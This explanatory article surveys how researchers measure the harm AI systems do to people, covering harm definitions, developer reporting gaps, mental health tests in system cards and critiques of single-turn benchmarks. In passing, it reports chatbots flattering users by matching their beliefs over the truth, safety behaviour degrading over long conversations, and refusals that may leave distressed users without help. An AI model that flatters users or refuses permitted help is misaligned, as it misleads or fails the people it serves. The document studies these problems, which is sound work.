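# Measuring the Harm AI Systems Do to People

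## What does it mean to measure harm to a person from an AI system?

Measuring harm from an AI system means finding out who is worse off, by how much, and whether the system contributed. The person harmed may be a user who asks a chatbot about a rash or a break-up, or keeps one for company. It may also be someone who has never opened a chatbot but depends on a hospital, bank or tax office that uses an AI system to sort its cases.

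Researchers have long tested AI systems, mostly for what the systems can do. An evaluation is a systematic test of how a system behaves, and a benchmark is a standard set of tests and scoring rules for comparing systems. Researchers usually test a model, the trained program that produces the answers, but the system people use also includes memory, filters and any instructions a company has added. Fewer evaluations follow the people who use these systems, even though AI use is now common. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how users change over repeated chatbot sessions, cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day.

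### Hazard, harm and impact

Anyone measuring harm has to distinguish between hazards, harms and impacts, which people often blur in everyday speech. A hazard is something that could hurt a person, such as a wet floor. A harm occurs when a person is made worse off, such as when someone slips and breaks a wrist. An impact is any effect, good or bad. A warning sign beside the wet floor has an impact because people walk around it.

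The best-known official definitions take the same approach. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote them in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises governments on policy. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. An AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to such harm, and near misses count as hazards. The harms they list include injury to health (including psychological harm), violations of rights and damage to property. They included "series of events" partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one, which matters for chatbots because a harm may have no specific date.

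Safety engineers use "hazard" a little more narrowly, to mean a condition in which some measurable feature of a system has moved outside its safe range. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows its terms from them. A lending model that approves one group far less often than another is in a hazardous state, and the harm occurs when a particular applicant goes without the loan.

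Impact needs the most care, because a change in a person is easy to mistake for damage. People ask for advice to change their minds or their plans. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely, and they cite a study that found people felt less lonely for a while after using an AI companion. They conclude that an evaluator has to specify the bad outcome and then examine how it relates to AI use. Calling someone "worse off" also implies a comparison with how they would otherwise have fared, which nobody can observe directly.

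### What makes a harm an AI harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built its AI Harm Framework after its staff had spent a year annotating about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports. As Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set it out, a case needs four elements:

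- an entity, which can be a person, a group, a company or a place;
- a harm that the entity experienced, or could have experienced;
- a direct link between that harm and the system's behaviour;
- an AI system.

The link between the AI system and the harm is the hardest requirement to meet. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after a maintenance check. The train ran on AI, but the crash does not count because the AI had no part in it. A 2018 crash in Arizona does count, because a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian after its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. The last element, that the system must be AI, also excludes some real injuries. For decades American hospitals used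 a formula for kidney function that included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients. CSET does not count this as an AI harm, because a fixed formula falls outside its definition of AI.

CSET also separates harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. Suppose a self-driving car cannot detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures someone, CSET records a harm event. If a pedestrian jumps clear, CSET records a near-miss. If the junction is empty, CSET records a "harm issue", because the same failure could plausibly hurt someone later.

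Harms also differ in whether an outsider can verify them. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, can be checked. Intangible harm, such as distress or unequal treatment, can't be observed directly, though its consequences may be visible. One case can involve both. In 2018 journalists discovered that a risk prediction system at the Dutch tax authority had wrongly flagged thousands of families for child-care benefit fraud. Many fell into debt when their payments stopped, which is a tangible harm. The system had also treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, so it disproportionately flagged immigrant families. CSET classifies this unequal treatment as intangible harm.

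The framework works best for crashes and financial losses. When CSET adapted it to the incident database, the staff stopped trying to separate actual from potential harm in intangible cases because the reports rarely had enough detail. They also left psychological harm out of the categories they recorded and deferred severity to later work. These omissions matter to anyone worried about how chatbots affect their users' minds.

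### From the model to the person

In Arizona the model's mistake and the death were moments apart. Other harms take months to develop and depend on what the person does in the meantime, so it helps to lay out the steps between what the software does and what happens to the person. Published accounts divide these steps differently, and together they give five. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish a system's capabilities, its behaviours and its impacts. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, use three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and what it does to society, the economy and the environment. Li and colleagues separate the system's behaviour, the pattern of use and the outcome for the user, and warn that measures of these are "not interchangeable".

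| Link | What an evaluator can observe | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the model | Training data, filters, skills, energy use | Access to the model or its data |
| Behaviour | Answers to chosen prompts | A set of prompts and a scoring rule |
| Use over time | How often someone returns, what they ask, what they disclose | Conversation records or repeated surveys, with consent |
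| Change in a person's life | Mood, friendships, health, money, studies | Volunteers, months of follow-up, a fair comparison |
| Effects on groups | Differences between populations, effects on people near the user | Data on many people, including non-users |

A first-year student might talk to a companion chatbot every night from September to May. Developers train many models on people's preferences between answers, and Li and colleagues cite research showing that this can favour replies that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Any such tendency is a property of the model and exists before the student's first conversation.

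A chatbot's behaviour is what a user sees on the screen. One evening she might write that her roommate ignored her at dinner. The chatbot acknowledges that this hurt, suggests a plausible motive for the roommate and says nothing forbidden. That reply would pass a safety test, and so would each of the several hundred that follow on later nights. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations between people and chatbots, scores how a model answers at a given point in a conversation, but it cannot measure how the model's earlier replies led the conversation to that point.

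The third link is the habit she has formed by November of telling the chatbot things she used to tell her sister. *Tailored to you* gives some reason to expect this. Participants in every group felt closer to the chatbot as the sessions went on, and they volunteered more about themselves, though the study's design could not show that one led to the other. Such patterns appear only across a sequence of sessions. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts, where months of sessions can reveal a trend that a single session would miss.

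By spring she sees her friends less and feels worse. This is the first point at which anyone could speak of harm, but the cause is unclear. The chatbot might be making her sad, she might be turning to it because she is sad, or both. In CSET's terms, the entity is obvious and the harm is intangible, but nobody can yet establish a direct link between the harm and the chatbot.

The closest evidence on lives like hers comes from a study of adults who use Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more deeply engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Both associations were modest. The researchers asked about in-person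 contact only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so the study cannot show which came first. About 63% of the original participants never returned, and heavier users were more likely to drop out. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, which helps but cannot recover the missing answers. The study makes the student's story plausible but does not show that the chatbot caused her decline.

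The fifth link covers people who never used the chatbot, such as her friends, who have lost some of her company. Zhang and colleagues argue that such losses could add up across a community if many people withdrew in the same way, but they surveyed only users and have no data on the users' friends.

Measurement becomes much more expensive further along this chain. An evaluator can send a model ten thousand prompts in an afternoon, score the replies by a fixed rule and repeat the test the next week. The evaluator can also publish a bad answer for anyone to inspect, but a person's slow loss of confidence in their own judgement leaves no comparable record. Long studies of people also have problems that money only partly solves. Mitchell and colleagues list dropout, concerns about privacy and surveillance, unrepresentative volunteers, and participants who behave differently because they know someone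 is logging their conversations.

Measuring early costs less, but the better reason to do it is that a developer can test behaviour before release, before anyone is harmed. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues for behavioural tests on that ground. Proof at the fourth link comes only after some people are worse off.

Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. More measures assessed the model (57%) or its output (43%) than how users interact with the output (25%), and some assessed more than one of these.

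### Proxy, validity and reliability

When an evaluator measures an early link to learn about a later one, the measure is a proxy. For example, a parent who suspects an infection takes the child's temperature, because temperature is easy to measure and the infection can't be seen. The reading is useful because fever and infection often occur together, but it misleads when they don't. In AI, evaluators count how often a chatbot flatters people as a proxy for harm to its users. They also measure the electricity a model uses as a proxy for harm to the environment, although Weidinger and colleagues note that the actual effect depends on local conditions, such as the water supply that cools the data centre.

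Proxies are hard to avoid because much of what matters is abstract. Nobody can observe loneliness or dependence directly, just as political scientists can't directly observe democracy. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI evaluators face the same problem social scientists have worked on for over fifty years, and should use the same methods. They recommend first defining the concept precisely and identifying its visible signs, then building the instrument, and then questioning whether it works.

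Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of fitness, since someone who takes up weightlifting may get heavier and fitter at once. Because validity depends on what a measure is used to claim, Wallach and colleagues insist that evaluators check it again whenever they use a measure in a new setting. A flattery score may measure flattery well but provide little evidence of whether the student is worse off in May.

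A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. A scale that gives three different weights in one minute is unreliable, and so is an exam whose grade depends on which teacher marks it. CSET's annotators ran into the second problem with the case of a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so that viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call that an inconvenience and others would call it emotional distress to the fans or the referee, so a count of harms depends on who does the counting. Changing a questionnaire between surveys can also make results inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues asked users in the first survey to pick one main purpose for their chatbot use, and in the second to rate several purposes separately. The new question was better, but it made the two years harder to compare, because a difference in the answers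 could come from the change in the question.

A measure can be reliable without being valid. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is consistent but wrong. Automated tests of chatbots have an advantage in consistency because a computer can apply the same rule to every answer, but their scores may not measure harm to people. One way to check is to see whether the scores predict what later happens to users. Rismani and colleagues searched their 791 measures and found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or its output, to a harm that users later experienced.

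## What do developers and outside evaluators measure now?

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, a document that describes the model and gives results from the company's own tests. Testing by a model's developer is called first-party evaluation. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders carry out third-party evaluation and publish their results in papers or on leaderboards, which rank models on the same test. Both groups use "societal impact" to cover very different things, from slurs in a model's answers to the carbon emissions from training it.

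Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) tried to organize these measures in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They held two workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, and a team then spent a year collecting existing tests. Their list has two levels. Base-level evaluation examines a model and its components, such as the training data, before anyone has decided what to use it for. The people-and-society level covers what happens once people start using it. No list of this kind is generally accepted, but researchers have since used this one to survey what developers and outsiders report.

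### The seven base-level categories

Bias in this list means stereotypes and demeaning portrayals. To test for it, an evaluator can have a model write many passages about people from different groups and compare how hostile the passages are. Such tests raise false alarms. For example, a test may flag a true statement that many people in some population are lactose intolerant.

Sensitive content includes hate speech, threats and sexual material. Evaluators often run a model's answers through Google's Perspective API, a program that scores text for toxicity. It tends to flag harmless text that names an identity group and to miss coded insults. Its scores also change when Google updates it, so studies that used different versions are hard to compare.

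Developers and outside evaluators treat unequal performance as a separate category, because a model can produce nothing insulting about a group and still work badly for its members. They usually give the model the same tasks in several languages or dialects and report each result separately, because an overall average would hide the gaps. For smaller languages there is often too little data to be confident in the result.

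To test for privacy leaks, an evaluator with access to the training data can give the model the start of a document and check whether it reproduces the rest, which might include a phone number or a medical record. People can use a tool called ProPILE to check whether a model is likely to reveal their own details.

Another three categories concern the cost of making and running the model:

- Environmental cost: software such as CodeCarbon estimates emissions while a model trains or runs. Researchers have not agreed on what a full footprint should include, such as the manufacture of the chips.
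- Financial cost: an evaluator can multiply the hours of computing by the hourly price. Solaiman and colleagues include this because high costs limit who can build or use AI. Users of some languages also pay more, because companies charge by the token (a chunk of text) and the software splits languages it has rarely seen into more tokens.
- Data and moderation labour: workers, often hired through contractors, label training data and review graphic material. An evaluator can check their pay, breaks and access to trauma support against published standards such as the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles.

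Labour is the category that comes closest to asking how particular people fare. The others mostly examine text, electricity or money.

The people-and-society level has five headings: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. The first includes overreliance on a system's answers. Solaiman and colleagues found fewer ready-made tests for long-term effects, such as those on jobs, because these depend so much on how people use the system. To show that a stereotype in a model's output led to discrimination, for instance, an evaluator has to study actual decisions about people.

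### What gets reported

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed current practice in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, using the seven base-level categories. Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models. They also collected 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who had tested their own models alongside other companies'. Some team members had worked on models or tests in the sample. The team disclosed this and scored that work by the same rules as the rest.

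Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each report in each category from 0 to 3. For bias, a report scored 0 if it gave no information about a test, 1 if it contained only a statement like "we check for bias," and 2 if it gave a result on a named benchmark without much explanation. To earn 3, it had to describe the method and its limits well enough for a reader to understand or repeat the test. The rules were looser for environmental impact and financial cost, where naming the type of chip was enough for a 1 because a reader could use it to make an estimate. When two volunteers independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85% of them.

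First-party evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison makes developers look somewhat worse than they are, because a release report scored 0 for any category it skipped, while outside evaluations were counted only in the categories they tested. About two-thirds of the scores for release reports are zeros, and the rest average about 1.7, which is still well below 2.64. Outside evaluations may also have scored higher because Reuel and colleagues accepted outside papers only if they had passed peer review, and reviewers tend to insist on a description of the method. Reuel and colleagues also found less detail from developers in a statistical model that accounted for the year and the developer's type and location. The difference was clear in six of the seven categories, and they had no outside results for the seventh, labour.

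The first-party average of 0.77 can also mislead because it includes tests that developers published months or years after release. Release reports alone average about 0.56. The sector averages cover only release reports, so 0.56 is the right figure to compare them with. Academic developers averaged 0.77, industry and non-profits each averaged 0.56, and government bodies averaged 0.36. Academic developers therefore did better than average, although their score happens to match the overall first-party figure.

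| Category | Release reports scoring above 0 | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

One outside source can supply many of the results in the last column because it may test many models. About half of these results concern sensitive content, which outsiders can test by sending prompts to a model. But outsiders cannot find out how many people labelled the training data, or in which countries, unless the developer tells them. Only 8.06% of release reports mentioned this labour, so for most models nobody outside the company can say how those workers fared.

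Developers also report less detail than they used to. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for their reporting on environmental cost. A year later the average was 0.5, and by the third quarter of 2025 it was 0.18. For bias, the average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. New developers who never reported much could account for part of these declines, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta gave detailed bias results for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

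Reporting partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025. The average across all categories rose from 0.28 to 0.66, with bias back up to 1.09 and sensitive content at 1.36. Only eleven models came out that quarter, so a few thorough reports could account for much of the rise. Environmental reporting continued to fall, and labour stayed at zero.

Some results come out only after a model is released. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared about a year and a half after the model did, by which time many people had already chosen to use it.

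The scores measure how fully someone reported a test, not how good the test was. A developer could earn a 3 for a carefully documented bias test that compares only men and women. Wallach and colleagues think poor tests are common in AI evaluation, and quote a journalist who called them "a tangle of sloppy tests". Reuel and colleagues say reporting has to come first, because nobody can assess the quality of a test that a developer hasn't described.

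They also left out the people-and-society level, reasoning that those effects depend on how a model is used, which the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know. This is a fair way to limit a study, but a developer could score 3 in all seven categories without studying any users.

### Why developers leave tests out

To find out what caused these gaps, the researchers interviewed ten people who design, run or oversee evaluations. Five worked at for-profit companies and the others at non-profits, universities and a civil society organisation. All were in North America or Europe, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals, so the interviewees' views may not be typical.

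Several of the reasons they gave were commercial. One company employee said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A university researcher said companies worry about toxic output because it embarrasses them, and that bias and unequal performance are less likely to do so. This fits the finding that sensitive content gets the most attention.

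Some interviewees also mentioned politics. One said their company played down bias in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies preferred to report nothing.

Others described practical obstacles. Some categories have no good tests, and designing tests takes a lot of time. A non-profit interviewee said there were too few researchers to do the work. Even a willing developer may struggle to calculate emissions from its electricity use, because some firms that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are.

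Reuel and colleagues accept that a lack of methods explains the gaps in privacy and labour. It does not explain the fall in environmental reporting, which they attribute to changed incentives, because developers had reported environmental impacts a few years earlier. They recommend standard reporting templates and legal protection for companies that disclose problems in good faith. They also warn that publicising the gaps could encourage companies to fill them in their reports without testing any better.

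### Mental health tests in system cards

None of the seven categories clearly covers users who come to depend on a chatbot. Developers began to publish tests for this at about the time Reuel and colleagues finished collecting reports. OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* in October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts and changing how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI created new tests for the update, including one for mental health and one for emotional reliance, which it defines as unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. Another AI model, called a judge model, checks whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policies.

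Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives OpenAI's figures for how often answers matched the behaviour the company wanted. The rate rose from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% for conversations with signs of psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. These are large changes in behaviour, but OpenAI wrote both the standard and the tests, and the figures don't show whether any users were better off.

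By September 2026 the tests had become more realistic. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran extended conversations between the model and simulated users who tried to draw out bad replies and reacted to what the model had just written. The conversations covered mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and OpenAI reports that Astra did better on all three than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also separately tests how the model treats users under 18, including on eating disorders and emotional reliance.

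In the simulated conversations, the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. This is an improvement on OpenAI's usual test, which checks only the last message, but a conversation with one dangerous reply among fifty would still score 98%. OpenAI also built these tests around cases its earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying them by the number of ChatGPT users would therefore not give a valid estimate of how many people receive a harmful reply.

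The same card has results from HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' questions. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer answers can earn more points just by covering more ground. The company revised Astra's health scores less than three weeks after publishing the card, because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

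Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests similar behaviour. In December 2025 it explained that it writes single messages about suicide and self-harm to test its models. Some are written as if by a person in clear danger, some are harmless (a question about prevention research, for example), and some are ambiguous. The mix matters because a model that refused to discuss suicide at all would do well on the dangerous messages but fail to help everyone else. A system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 has sections on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, child safety and political bias, and includes a standard bias benchmark.

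These cards sometimes report that a new model does worse than earlier ones. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai, and said it was working on the problem in training. People who use the same model through another company's app may not benefit from those instructions. In September Anthropic reported mixed results for the next version, Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The system prompt on claude.ai again helped.

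Outside evaluators have also started to test how chatbots respond to signs of suicide risk. Mpathic, a Seattle company, found that leading chatbots mostly avoid dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but do worse when the signs of risk are subtle or emerge over a long conversation (Axios, 2026).

### Counting users and output

Adoption and productivity figures are another common kind of societal impact metric. An adoption figure counts the people who used a system in a given period, or the share of people in a survey who say they use one. *Tailored to you*, for example, cites surveys of daily AI use. Such figures show how widely a system has spread, but they count all users the same way. A student who talks to a companion chatbot every night adds one to the weekly total in both September and May, whether or not she is worse off by May.

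Productivity figures usually compare what workers produce with the hours they work. Weidinger and colleagues place them in the outermost of their three layers, along with studies of how AI may affect the labour market. Unlike a bias score, a productivity figure measures something that has happened outside the model, but it can miss harm to individuals. If a call centre adopts a chatbot, handles more calls per hour and dismisses a fifth of its staff, its productivity rises, and the figure no longer includes the people who lost their jobs. Weidinger and colleagues also mention studies of particular industries, which are more likely to show who lost out.

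Adoption figures can help measure harm by turning a count of reports into a rate. A hundred reports of injury amount to one for every ten users if a thousand people use a system, but one for every million users if a hundred million do.

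## Why can a system pass these tests and still harm people?

A chatbot can pass all of these tests and still leave someone worse off, because most of the tests examine its answers and not how those answers affect people. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper calling for new kinds of evaluation, describes benchmarks as tools for "first order" questions about what a system can do, judged by its immediate output. How people use that output and how it affects them are separate questions, which researchers mostly study in other fields. Better tests of output would close only part of this gap.

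### Harm that builds up

Most safety tests score one answer to one prompt, so they can miss harms that build up over repeated exchanges. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. It calls these "interaction harms" and includes common worries about chatbots, such as unhealthy attachment, manipulation and relying on AI instead of thinking. In many of the longer tests, the tester plays an attacker trying to make the model misbehave, which is not how a lonely or worried person uses a chatbot.

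Ibrahim and colleagues describe three ways harm can build up. Small effects can add up, as when a manager reads hundreds of slightly biased assessments of job applicants and gradually judges applicants differently. A user can grow attached to a chatbot over many conversations, even if its warmth would mean little in one. The model's behaviour can also change as a conversation goes on. In one study they cite, models sometimes expressed humanlike desires only after a few turns.

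The evidence is strongest for changes in the model's behaviour. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn. It also discusses a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm that OpenAI published in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as the conversation got longer, a decline that a test of single messages would have missed. The October version was more stable.

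Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, think most of the longer tests are still too short. Many stop after five turns, which keeps them cheap to run and easy to check, but harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They point out that medical schools assess trainee doctors over a whole interview with an actor playing a patient.

Even a very long test would miss harm if every reply in it was acceptable. Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can develop even when no reply is overtly unsafe. The student who talks to a companion chatbot every night could have all three. The evidence for these harms is weaker because it comes from clinicians' accounts and from surveys that link heavy use to poor mental health but usually can't show which came first.

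### Tests without a real user

Ibrahim and colleagues also object that tests don't account for differences between users. Researchers or paid online workers write most of the prompts, but real users differ in background, expertise and state of mind. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one study in which models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on the user's apparent identity, and another in which models gave more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English. A model can therefore do well on standard prompts and still respond badly to some users.

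The same answer can also affect two people differently. Suppose a chatbot replies kindly and accurately to a message about low mood. Two readers feel reassured, but one calls a doctor the next day and the other puts off the call for months. An evaluator who sees only the reply would give it the same score in both cases.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators concentrate too much on how well AI performs on its own. How people use a system also affects whether it harms others who never use it. A hiring manager might trust an AI's biased assessment and reject a good applicant, or might notice the bias and disregard the assessment.

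### Measuring behaviour and assuming the effect

An evaluator can often tell whether a passage is hateful by reading it. But, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, finding manipulative language in an answer does not show that it changed anyone's decision. To learn that, evaluators have to study the people who read the answer. A test that counts manipulative phrases and reports the total as harm has a validity problem, even if the count is accurate.

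Behaviour that looks safe can also hurt someone. Many chatbots refuse to continue when a user mentions suicide, and a test for dangerous content counts the refusal as a success. Morrin and colleagues doubt that refusing is always harmless. In psychotherapy, patients whose treatment ends early tend to do worse, and people who call crisis lines often improve during the call. Morrin and colleagues say these findings do not prove that any particular chatbot rule causes harm, but they think developers should base such rules on evidence.

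They also warn that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users can write similar things even though one is calm and the other is in danger, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

### The evaluation that Ibrahim and colleagues propose

Their proposal has three parts. The evaluator first chooses a realistic situation, specifying what the user wants from the system and who could be hurt. The evaluator then writes down a suspected chain of causes from a property of the model to a change in a person, which shows what to vary and measure. Finally, the evaluator decides how to involve people, whether through records of real conversations, a controlled study or simulated users.

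Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a person who relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and delays getting professional help. An evaluator might suspect that warmer replies increase trust, and that trust leads people to put off seeing a doctor. To test this, the evaluator could give some volunteers a warm version of the chatbot and others a plainer one, measure their trust with an established questionnaire, and later ask whether they had made an appointment. The researchers also suggest recording how many questions people ask, whether they follow the AI's advice and whether they later regret a decision.

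If the warmer version did delay care, evaluators could go back to testing cheaply, using ordinary prompts to check new models for the same kind of warmth. They would then have evidence of what a high score meant for users.

The paper proposes a design but does not report results from using it. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge several obstacles. Researchers can't ethically expose people to serious harm to study it, so they suggest simulated users for some questions, such as how chatbots affect young people. But simulations can misrepresent people from marginalised groups. Companies hold the best records of real conversations and have reasons not to share them. Controlled studies may also miss wider changes, such as how a profession works once most of its members use AI.

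### No follow-up and few thresholds

*Measuring What Matters*, the review by Rismani and colleagues, shows how far published measures are from this kind of evaluation. The team searched two databases of computing research for measures of 11 ethical principles, including fairness, privacy and dignity. They screened 1,618 papers by title and abstract, read 593 in full and kept 257, which contained 791 measures.

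The record for each measure lists the part of the system it examined, the property it measured, the hazard a bad result would indicate and the harm that could follow. For a lending model, the property might be how approvals are split between men and women.

Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. The other seven principles, including dignity and autonomy, together made up about 10%. Some measures fell under more than one principle. Rismani and colleagues also sorted the measures by the main type of harm.

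| Type of harm | Measures | What they commonly examine |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to relationships, privacy, agency or well-being | 231 | Privacy leaks, influence on users' decisions, offensive text |
| Harm to society | 205 | Whether people can understand the system, energy use |
| Loss of money or opportunities | 198 | How loans and other benefits are shared between groups |
| Demeaning or missing portrayals | 104 | Stereotypes, groups left out of data or results |
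| Worse service for some groups | 53 | Differences in accuracy |

Of the 231 measures in the first row, 107 concern privacy, so the row is less encouraging for anyone worried about chatbots' effects on users than its total suggests. Some of the well-being measures don't involve users at all. The HONEST score, for example, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. The team found no measures of violence carried out with the help of technology, and the measures of harm to society covered only lost information and environmental damage.

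The papers also rarely discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring, and the few that did tracked energy use or emissions. A bias score measured at release can't show whether the bias has grown since.

Only 213 of the 791 measures, or 27%, had a stated criterion for judging the result. Most of these concerned fairness, and few of the papers discussed where the threshold should be. One common rule of thumb requires the approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. A bank that approves 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women would just pass. If the men and women are equally creditworthy, 10 of every 100 women are denied a loan they would have received at the men's rate.

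Thresholds are more useful when someone has tied them to outcomes. Doctors worry about high blood pressure because long studies have linked particular readings to a risk of stroke. But OpenAI's score of 97% on emotional reliance comes with no estimate of how many users are harmed at that level, or how many fewer would be harmed at 99%.

The review's finding that nobody had traced a measure to a later harm applies only to the 257 papers it covered, not to all research on AI. The database search ended in August 2023, so the review misses newer tests of chatbots. It also covers only peer-reviewed computing research, and studies that follow people's health are more likely to appear in medical or psychology journals. Another limit is that the lead author did most of the sorting, although two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures and agreed on an approach.

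### Khan's case and the comparison with social media

Imran Khan, who leads psychosocial evaluation at the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, took a similar argument to a wider audience in 2026. He wrote an essay on how AI affects people's minds and relationships, and Vanessa Bates Ramirez then interviewed him for IEEE Spectrum under the title *Why Aren't We Measuring How AI Affects Humans?*

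Khan describes three linked problems. The first is that people don't agree on what to measure. Khan compares researchers who settle for easy proxies, such as flattery, to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is there.

Second, the tools are new and unvalidated. Besides the short length of most tests, Khan mentions that judge models can be biased towards models from their own family, and that evaluators often test a model without the instructions and design of the app people use.

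The third reason is weak infrastructure. Most teams build their tests from scratch, with their own terms and scoring rules, and few can get records of real conversations. If two teams define "dependence" differently, their results can't be combined or properly compared.

Khan also questions whether people's choices show what is good for them. He says he would probably eat a doughnut if someone put it in front of him, even though he wants to eat less sugar. By the same reasoning, a user may return to a chatbot every night and still wish they used it less, so usage figures are poor evidence of benefit.

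He proposes an independent field of research with shared methods and data. He hopes public scores would make companies compete to support critical thinking and human connection, as they now compete on coding. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Measure What AI Can Do* (2026), an August podcast episode, describes Humane Evals, a program that is recruiting researchers to build such tests.

Khan's account of the tools is well supported, but he has less evidence for his hope about competition. His example is that OpenAI changed a ChatGPT model after complaints that it flattered users. By his own account, OpenAI was responding to public pressure, which doesn't show that it would respond to a benchmark score. He also writes that companies don't publish their data or detailed methods. OpenAI and Anthropic do publish some mental health tests, and Khan told IEEE Spectrum that both had worked with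 researchers on published studies, but outsiders still can't see most of the underlying conversations.

Khan argues by analogy with social media. He says people raised concerns about depression and body image more than a decade ago, but by the time the evidence was strong enough to act on, a generation of teenagers had grown up on the platforms. He expects AI to leave less time to act, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Aza Raskin, a cofounder of the same organisation, argues in Fast Company Middle East's *Can AI be humane?* that the incentives that distorted social media are now shaping AI.

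The comparison with social media is a good reason to start collecting data early, but it can't show whether, or how much, chatbots harm people. Researchers still disagree about how much social media has harmed teenagers. Even Khan, who calls the evidence "cast-iron", lists confusing correlation with causation among the mistakes AI researchers might repeat. Chatbots are also easier to test than social media, because a developer can run thousands of conversations with a chatbot before releasing it. What people see on social media depends on what other users post, which a company can't fully reproduce in a test.

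### The case for cheap tests

A defender of these tests can reply that failing one is more informative than passing it. If a model gives dangerous advice when asked a simple question, the developer should fix it without waiting for a study of users. Most of the criticisms above are reasons not to treat a pass as proof of safety, so the tests are still useful for finding failures like this. Some critics even want more behavioural testing. Psychiatric Times' *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (2026), a commentary that accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT recklessly, calls for stress tests of all new models before release.

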